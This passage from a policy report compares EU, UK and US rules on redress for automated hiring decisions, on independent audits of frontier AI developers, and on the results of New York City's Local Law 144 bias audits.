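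Under the 2024 Act, a provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is used in an area listed in Annex III, for example because it only puts CVs into a standard format. It cannot decide this for software that profiles people, which a tool for scoring applicants normally does. A provider that makes this decision must enter the system in a public database. The Commission's proposal to abolish this duty was disputed.

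The European Commission argued that abolishing the registration requirement would save money and protect exempt providers from liability for failing to register. Authorities could still demand a provider's written assessment, overrule it and impose fines, and anyone who suspected abuse could complain under Article 85. But without the database, outsiders would have struggled to find out which companies had claimed the exemption, and therefore whom to suspect.

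Parliament and the Council kept registration, which they called crucial for "effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they deleted two items from the entry: the provider's summary of why the system was not high-risk, and the list of countries where it was available. The public can still see that a company has claimed an exemption and which legal condition it relies on. The provider now has to give its reasons only to an authority that asks for them, so it is answerable to fewer outsiders than before.

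Equality bodies also have a less direct route to documents, because they must now request information held under the Act from the market surveillance authority. That authority must obtain the information from the company if necessary and pass it on without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly, and they and the market surveillance authorities must now help each other. Whether the change is a loss will depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority works.

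The amendments do not show accountability weakening first. The delay applies to internal risk management and record-keeping as well as notice to applicants, and legislators softened an internal duty, the one on staff knowledge, without changing the wording of either individual right. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had mainly gained time. That describes the legal text fairly, but the 16-month delay can decide whether someone rejected by software in 2027 has a right to an explanation.

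### What data-protection law already provides

Since 25 May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has provided some of what the AI Act postpones. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and the organisation normally has one month to reply. A job applicant's score is personal data, and the software vendor usually processes it on the employer's behalf, so the request goes to the employer.

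The GDPR has stronger rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. This is the closest EU law comes to a general right of appeal against automated decisions, but the organisation hears the appeal itself.

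An employer can try to avoid these rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow looks similar, but applying the ruling to recruitment is an extrapolation.

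The court dealt with explanations on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The company that made the assessment would not explain it properly and relied partly on trade secrets. The court ruled that:

- the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data;
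- a complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation;
- the company might meet the duty by showing how different personal data would have changed the result;
- if it invoked trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The last point prevents a company from deciding alone what it can keep secret. The third would be useful in hiring. If an applicant learned that a graduation date of 2014 instead of 1994 would have raised her rating from low to good, she would have some evidence of age discrimination.

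According to BEUC, the court's reasoning should also determine what counts as a "meaningful" explanation under the AI Act, since Article 86 uses the same word and serves a similar purpose. That is plausible, but the case concerned the GDPR, whose right to an explanation is for automated decisions. The AI Act's right can also apply when a human took a real part. Until the high-risk rules start, a company therefore has a reason to insist that a human took a real part, since the GDPR's right would then not apply.

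Complainants are better placed under the GDPR than under Article 85. A data-protection authority must tell them the outcome, and they can take it to court if it ignores them for three months. They can also sue the organisation for compensation, including for distress. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to damages, so a claimant must prove that it harmed her. A job applicant may be able to prove that the employer withheld an explanation, but not that she would otherwise have got the job.

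### Two directives on liability

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people with this kind of proof. It would have changed how a claimant could prove fault and causation. It would not have created a new right to compensation, and national law would still have determined who was liable for what.

1. A claimant with a plausible case could have asked a court to order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, after first trying to get the evidence from them directly.
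2. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care the evidence was meant to prove.
3. If the claimant established such a breach, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the software's output, the court could have presumed that it did. The claimant still had to prove that the output caused the harm.

The defendant could have rebutted both presumptions. The Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of a case the directive would make easier. An applicant might have obtained logs and test results she could not have known to ask for, but not records that nobody had kept, such as the missing ages in Mobley's lawsuit.

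The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and said it would consider whether to try another approach. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, objected that this would benefit large technology companies. The withdrawal fits the prediction that duties outsiders can enforce are the ones to disappear, but the Commission's stated reason suggests that legislators were deadlocked, and Voss's objection does not show that companies caused the deadlock. Some legislators had thought the proposal premature so soon after the AI Act.

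Legislators did adopt a companion law, the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Courts can order it to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. The abandoned proposal would have given courts similar powers.

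The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive helps someone injured by a warehouse robot with evidence, but it offers little help to someone wrongly rejected for a job in the same warehouse, because it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its recitals exclude discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss as grounds for a claim. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a rejected applicant who became clinically depressed might try to sue, but she would have to prove that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

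### Contestability and redress in Britain

Under the British government's 2023 principle of contestability and redress, people should be able to contest a harmful AI decision "where appropriate". The principle was policy, not law, so an applicant could not base a court claim on it. The government gave regulators no new powers to apply it. Ministers expected eventually to require regulators by law to have due regard to the government's AI principles, but had not done so when they reported on the policy in February 2024. They did announce £10 million to improve regulators' expertise in AI.

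The data-protection regulator can fine an organisation or order it to change its practices, and the equality regulator can investigate unlawful discrimination. Neither can order an employer to compensate a rejected applicant, who has to go to a court or tribunal for that.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions, with effect from 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent before letting software alone make a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Age does not count as sensitive data, so an employer can now more easily let software reject applicants without a recruiter looking at them.

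In exchange, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement. Since 19 June 2026 organisations must also offer a way to complain about their use of personal data, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and report the outcome.

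Parliament thus weakened the limit on automated decisions but kept, and in places added to, the means of contesting them. If accountability were the first requirement to weaken, the reverse would have happened. However, the redress is mostly internal, because the company that rejected an applicant also reviews the rejection. Britain also has no equivalent of Article 86, so if a recruiter took a meaningful part in the decision, the applicant can ask for a copy of her score but has no specific right to learn how the software contributed.

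### One applicant's options

Suppose a 55-year-old accountant applies for a job at a private company in Dublin in December 2026. A vendor's software rates her a poor match, and a recruiter rejects her the same evening without opening her CV.

| Route | Against whom | Applies from | What she could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of her data (GDPR) | Employer | 25 May 2018 | Her score |
| Review and explanation of an automated decision (GDPR) | Employer | 25 May 2018 | A human review and reasons |
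| Age-discrimination claim (Irish law) | Employer | 18 October 1999 | Compensation |
| Complaint under the AI Act | Employer or vendor | 2 August 2026 | Perhaps an investigation |
| Explanation under the AI Act | Employer | 2 December 2027 | The software's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Product liability | Vendor | Software marketed after 9 December 2026 | Nothing for losing the job |
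| AI Liability Directive | None | Withdrawn | Nothing |

Her best first step is to ask the employer for her data and for an explanation. Until December 2027, nobody has to tell her that the company used high-risk software, so she may be acting on a guess. If the employer replies that a recruiter made the decision, she can argue that approving a score without reading the application was not a real decision. She can take that dispute to the Irish data-protection authority, which can demand any records the company has kept.

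The discrimination claim is the most direct route to compensation. She normally has six months to bring it, and Irish law caps most awards to job applicants at €13,000. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But she may struggle to obtain those facts. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that Meister had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what basis, though a judge could count its complete refusal to give information as one sign of discrimination.

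In Manchester, the same applicant could bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act, most of which has applied since October 2010, and could rely on the rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026. She could also use the company's complaints procedure. She would face the same argument about whether the recruiter's involvement was meaningful.

If the Dublin company rejected her again in January 2028, she could ask for an explanation under the AI Act even if the recruiter had read her CV carefully. But if the company were still using the 2026 version of the software, with no significant changes to its design, it could reply that the Act did not yet apply.

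## Audit duties in American law: removal and return

Within about two years, American legislators wrote independent audits into several AI safety bills, took them out, and made them compulsory in one state. The bills concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the European changes came in a single revision, so they give little evidence of which duty was weakened first. American legislatures print and date each version of a bill, so outsiders can see when legislators removed audits and what else they removed at the same time.

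### California's two attempts

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have read the unredacted safety records and sued for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions. He did not single out the audit requirement.

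Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report of June 2025 recommended third-party assessment of risks, on the principle of "trust but verify". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report, but at first left out audits.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection persuaded him to add audits. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the committee argued that no teacher would let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty, and that accountability should not have to wait for a catastrophe. It set the first audits for 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

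Even this version would have told the public little. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a high-level summary.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for just over six weeks. On 29 August the bill came out of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret, and Transformer reported days later that the requirement had been removed. The bill was amended again on 5 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

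| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Annual | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
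| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, in less detail |

Several other duties to outsiders weakened between July and September. A developer now had to report the theft of a model's weights only if somebody died or was injured. Instead of publishing its assessments of the risks from models it used internally, it had to send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

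The surviving provisions are still useful. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. They must also report critical incidents. Members of the public may report incidents too, but officials need not review the public's reports. The plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This gives outsiders some information about independent assessment, but the developer decides how much independent assessment to have.

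### Who asked for the cuts

In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the audits first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponents had asked for it. The committee quoted two letters from a coalition of trade associations that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Both letters discuss versions of the bill without audits, because the coalition wrote the first before the committee added the audits and the second after they were removed.

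Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Wiener had held talks with TechNet and Anthropic had given technical assistance. Wiener could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

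The debate over whistleblower protections is better documented. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm employees could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought the concern was legitimate and said the sponsors were trying to balance protecting the public with protecting trade secrets. Other early supporters of the bill, including Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, regretted the result.

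This is direct evidence that companies sought to weaken a duty that could have exposed them. For audits, the evidence shows only that the bill's opponents wanted changes and that removing audits was one of the concessions. Self-interest could explain both cases, but nobody has identified the company or the argument behind the removal of audits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had stronger audit requirements than California's. The version that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June 2025 required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting when the law took effect. The auditor could see unredacted material and had to report any breach of the law. The developer then had to publish the report with appropriate redactions, and the attorney general could demand a nearly unredacted copy.

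Six days later, according to the dates in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a new version came out with no audit requirement, and the legislature passed it on 12 June. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported concerns about the audits' effectiveness and their cost to developers, without identifying who had raised them.

The same amendments removed the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, explained that his office believed New York's labour law already covered most or all of that conduct. This is the argument that accountability has moved into other law. State law does protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the argument does not extend to audits, because no other New York law required outsiders to examine a frontier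 developer's safety plan.

Governor Kathy Hochul asked for much larger changes before she would sign the bill. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes her opening offer as a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, had lobbied her to match California, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That lobbying cannot explain the loss of the audit requirement, which had been removed from the bill six months earlier.

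| Subject | Version of 3 June 2025 | Passed 12 June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Annual, with a published report | None | None |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | None |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

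Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bores said the sponsors had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". They kept the 72-hour deadline, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. They also won a new state office to oversee developers, and a requirement that safety plans describe in "detail" how a company handles risks, not just how it approaches them.

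In its July analysis, the California Assembly committee cited the audits in New York's RAISE Act as a reason to add audits to SB 53. The committee linked to the 3 June version of the act, but New York had passed the act without audits a month before the analysis.

### Whether audits went first

New York is the clearest case in which an accountability duty was removed first. Audits and whistleblower protection were removed from the bill in June 2025, while the ban on dangerous releases and the higher fines lasted until the deal with Hochul in December. California's August amendments removed audits a week before legislators narrowed whistleblower protection and the duty to report stolen weights. But the same amendments also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million a year, so audits were not the only requirement weakened at that stage.

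The order in which provisions were weakened looks different if SB 1047 counts as California's first draft. Wiener never restored the ban on dangerous releases or the attorney general's power to seek damages, while audits returned within a year, though only for six weeks. On that reading, the provisions that disappeared first and most completely were those that could stop a product or make its developer pay for the harm.

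These are also only two states, and they did not act independently. The bills share whole passages, the same companies lobbied on both, and legislators in each state watched the other. Audits may also have been easy to give up because in California they were a recent addition that would have applied only after more than four years.

Both internal and external duties survived. Safety plans and internal governance remained, as the self-interest view predicts, but so did incident reports to the government, which can start an investigation that the company does not control.

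### What returned in 2026

New York finalized its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, without an audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would try to restore the requirement. They first succeeded in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but those audits check a particular tool for bias.

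| Measure | What it requires | Who is bound | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual independent audit of compliance | Large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration before offering or carrying out an AI audit | Auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Working groups on standards for verification bodies | A state agency | Signed 9 September 2026 |
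| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors, with recommendations | A commission of the legislature | A licensing bill possible in early 2027 |

Only the Illinois law requires an AI company to undergo an audit. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits begin a year later, and there are rules on what the auditor may see and what the developer must keep and publish. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. This suggests that only a handful of companies will need an audit, since the San Francisco Public Press counted five in the Bay Area that California's SB 53 would cover.

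The Illinois date is two years earlier than the one California legislators considered and abandoned. But the developer still hires the auditor, as it would have under all these bills. SB 315 also stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules, so they cannot add a stricter audit or a right of appeal.

The requirements in the California laws fall on those who carry out audits, so the laws are easy to overestimate from the phrase "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit must first register, and the state sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to bring interested groups together to write standards for independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems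 against the law. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, but the agency has to write the standards before anyone can be held to them.

These rules could still matter, because a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and a register gives the state some control over which auditors are available. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a licensing system, and places no duty on developers or auditors.

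New York has not restored the audit requirement it removed. A 2026 State Senate bill, with matching text in the Assembly, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year to report on whether they follow their safety plans. In late October, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* listed three states that had passed audit measures that year, and New York was not among them.

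Courts or Congress could also undo the return of audit duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. Illinois's first audits are still more than a year away.

### Why audits came back

One explanation for the return of audit duties is a scandal. The Transparency Coalition, which advises legislators on AI bills, wrote that the world learned of the need for safeguards from what it called "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models. When Newsom signed California's two laws, he said that "recent incidents" had reinforced the case for safeguards, but he didn't say which incidents he meant.

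The incident can have played only a limited role, because audits were already on the agenda. The Transparency Coalition itself says that state lawmakers had started before the incident, and older documents confirm this. The California committee's analysis of July 2025 mentions AB 1405 as one of several bills on AI auditing. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, more than three months before the *New York Times* article of 3 September that the Transparency Coalition cites on the incident. Newsom signed his two bills six days after that article appeared, so the publicity may have made a veto harder.

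A better explanation may be that the laws that dropped audits in 2025 made them easier to require in 2026. An auditor needs a standard to check a developer against, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Once two large states had settled what such a plan must contain, Illinois legislators could copy the text and add an audit duty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

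This sequence gives some support to the explanation from format. An audit duty is hard to write while companies' safety promises are vague, and becomes easier to write as the promises turn into documents with definite contents. But format cannot explain the removals, because California and New York legislators had already written workable audit clauses in 2025 that covered access, reports and penalties.

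Companies' interests may have shifted as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) counts industry leaders among those now calling for independent assessment. California's expert group had suggested that verified compliance with good practice could reduce a company's exposure in later lawsuits. A developer that must already follow its safety plan or pay a fine may find a favourable audit worth paying for, whereas an applicant's right to compensation offers it no similar benefit.

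The return of audits therefore counts against the idea that accountability only weakens. It better fits the self-interest view, which allowed that a clause might return once leaving it out became a disadvantage. The public record contains no evidence that SB 315's supporters changed any company's judgment of its own interests, rather than outvoting the companies that objected.

### What an injured person can do

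None of the frontier bills gave individuals much redress. Under SB 53 as it stood in July 2025, only the attorney general could seek penalties, and BillTrack50 notes that the RAISE Act expressly denied private citizens the right to sue. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general, but not victims, seek damages. New York's version of 3 June 2025 came closest to personal compensation, since a company that retaliated against a whistleblower could have had to pay that employee up to $10,000. The bills never offered redress to anyone else, so its absence from the final laws is not a weakening.

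SB 53 requires each developer to publish a way for people to contact it, but doesn't require the developer to answer. Transformer suggests that published safety plans could also help in an ordinary negligence case by showing a court what the industry considers reasonable care. The audits in Illinois might do the same if the published reports are detailed enough. But the plans concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so an auditor checking a plan would have no reason to ask how a hiring tool ranks older applicants.

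General law reaches further. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC needed no AI statute to do this, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive practices by almost any business. In Bovens's terms it is a forum that can compel answers, and it need not wait until 2028 to act. But the FTC decides what to investigate, and a person who complains to it has no right to a decision on her case.

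### The right to appeal in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, was the most ambitious American attempt to give that right to individuals. An employer that used high-risk AI to reject an applicant would have had to tell her the main reasons, let her correct wrong personal data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. An applicant will still be entitled to an explanation, to correct her data and to ask for human review, but the employer must provide the review only as far as it is commercially reasonable. That gives a company with thousands of rejected applicants an obvious argument for refusing.

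The replacement makes larger cuts elsewhere, dropping the duties to run a risk-management programme, to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators removed the first two, which are internal duties, but kept the appeal in a weaker form. If accountability to outsiders always weakened first, internal duties should have survived best. However, only the attorney general can enforce either version of the law, so an applicant whose employer ignores her request cannot sue under it, though she may still have a claim under discrimination law.

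### Notice and appeal in federal agencies

Requirements in federal guidance have survived in a similar way, but they have a different weakness because they bind government agencies, not private employers. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

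| Subject | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a person that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | No separate requirement |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | No separate requirement |

The requirement to offer an appeal survived a change of administration and of policy, while the audit requirement did not survive a single session of the New York legislature. But someone refused a benefit may now never learn that software played a part, and so may never ask for a review. Other laws may still require an agency to explain a refusal, but not necessarily to mention AI. The EU expert group similarly dropped its question about telling people how to seek redress.

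Audit duties and individual remedies therefore both survive in some form. Audit disappeared completely from two bills, then returned in a third state as a firm duty on a few very large companies. The right to appeal remains in Colorado law and federal guidance, but in both it now depends on what the organisation that made the decision considers reasonable or appropriate.

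## What audits achieve once they are required

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software and took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require companies to commission independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and city officials have since examined how it works, so it offers the best evidence yet on whether legally required audits make anyone accountable.

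### From an audit to a consequence

An auditor usually can't order a company to change its software or compensate anyone, so an audit leads to accountability only if somebody else can act on the result. Six conditions must be met before an audit of a hiring tool can help a rejected applicant.

| Step | What has to happen | Under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The duty covers the tool that scored her | The employer judges whether its tool is covered |
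| Access | The auditor gets the necessary data | The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data |
| Criteria | There is a standard the tool can fail | The auditor calculates ratios, but the law sets no minimum |
| Independence | The auditor has no stake in the result | The auditor may have no financial interest in the tool or the employer, but the employer hires the auditor |
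| Publication | Outsiders can find and understand the result | The employer posts a summary on its own website |
| Action | Somebody with power responds | The city can fine an employer for having no audit, but not for a bad result |

A failure at one step can make the others useless. A careful audit does not help the applicant if the employer keeps it secret, and publishing an audit helps little if its data are bad.

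Research on AI audits in general has reached similar conclusions. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane and colleagues compared audits by regulators, law firms, campaigners, journalists, academics and consultancies. They found that only some of these audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that the result depended on the surrounding institutions as well as on the auditors' methods.

### The ratio New York requires

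Auditors under Local Law 144 compare how a tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this comparison with a tool that decides who advances to the next stage. In the example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance.

1. The selection rate is 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women.
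2. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.
3. The "impact ratio" is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice is harming a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. If only 20 of the 100 women had advanced, their ratio would be 0.4. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might still lose a discrimination case under another law.

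The law also leaves out age and disability, so even a flawless audit of every tool that scored Derek Mobley would contain nothing about his claim of age discrimination.

Missing data can make the ratio misleading even for the groups the law covers. Suppose another 20 women applied in the example above without stating their sex. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their ratio about 0.67. If all advanced, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. In either case, the auditor would leave these 20 out of the calculation and publish a ratio of 0.8, along with the number left out.

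Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on real audits. Of the 116 audits they collected, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the researchers calculated how low each ratio could be. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is unlikely because it assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 per cent, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits meant to reveal bias.

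### What a job seeker could find

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports from 391 employers, and for the notices that employers must give applicants before using a tool. They spent up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for lower-paid work.

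| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers found published audits from fewer than one in twenty employers. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have used it in a way the law does not cover. Some may not have known about the law, or may have been looking for an auditor. Others may have had an audit but kept it secret or posted it where it was hard to find. Notices could also be missing from websites because employers are allowed to send them by e-mail or post.

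Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance": outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied, but they cannot confirm that one hasn't. The main cause is the law's definition of a covered tool. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other factor;
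- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, because an employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion needs no audit. Applicants have no way to check how much weight an employer gave the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

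Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments from the last round of consultation on the city's rules. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted the city to keep it, and the city did. People who knew how the law was drafted also told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

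This is good evidence for the self-interest explanation. The weakening is easy to miss because the audit requirement survived. A count of laws that require independent audits would include Local Law 144, even though fewer employers had to obey it.

### Which results employers publish

The audits that Wright and colleagues found were very favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Hiring tools may be fairer than their critics think, but auditors interviewed by Groves's team doubted it. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

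An employer with a bad result has a reason to do that. The highest city fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a group of applicants bring a case that would cost the employer much more. Wright and colleagues also learned that, before their search began, one employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups. The employer did not answer when they asked about it, and it may have stopped using the tool.

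Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their 116 audits. This is compatible with Wright's result because the two studies counted different things. Wright's 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, so an audit can have one low ratio among many high ones. Employers did publish some unfavourable figures, but the law did not require them to act on those figures.

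Other audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from that employer. Auditors may also use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and about 16 per cent of the reports used them. In at least one case, the auditor invented the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

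### Auditors, vendors and clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many described the same problem. The law requires employers to obtain an audit, but employers usually rent their software from vendors, and the city cannot easily regulate vendors based elsewhere. Auditors had to persuade vendors to hand over data, and some ran into confidentiality agreements. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance.

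Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One client without data on sex assumed half its applicants were women because about half the country's population is. The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' demographics, but interviewees said some still guessed from names. An auditor pointed out that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results."

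The law requires auditors to be independent but doesn't specify what qualifications they need. According to the interviews, some companies had asked another of their own departments to do the audit, while others hired firms that also advised them on improving their systems. Two interviewees contrasted this with financial auditing in the United States, where the law forbids auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit.

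Stricter separation would have a drawback, however. One auditor said that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. An outsider who refuses all contact may be fully independent but learn very little. The law lacked a professional body or regulator that could decide how much contact was too much.

Nobody in this arrangement works for the applicants. One interviewee said that auditors cared about applicants but could not be expected to meet both the applicants' needs and the company's.

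### Enforcement by complaint

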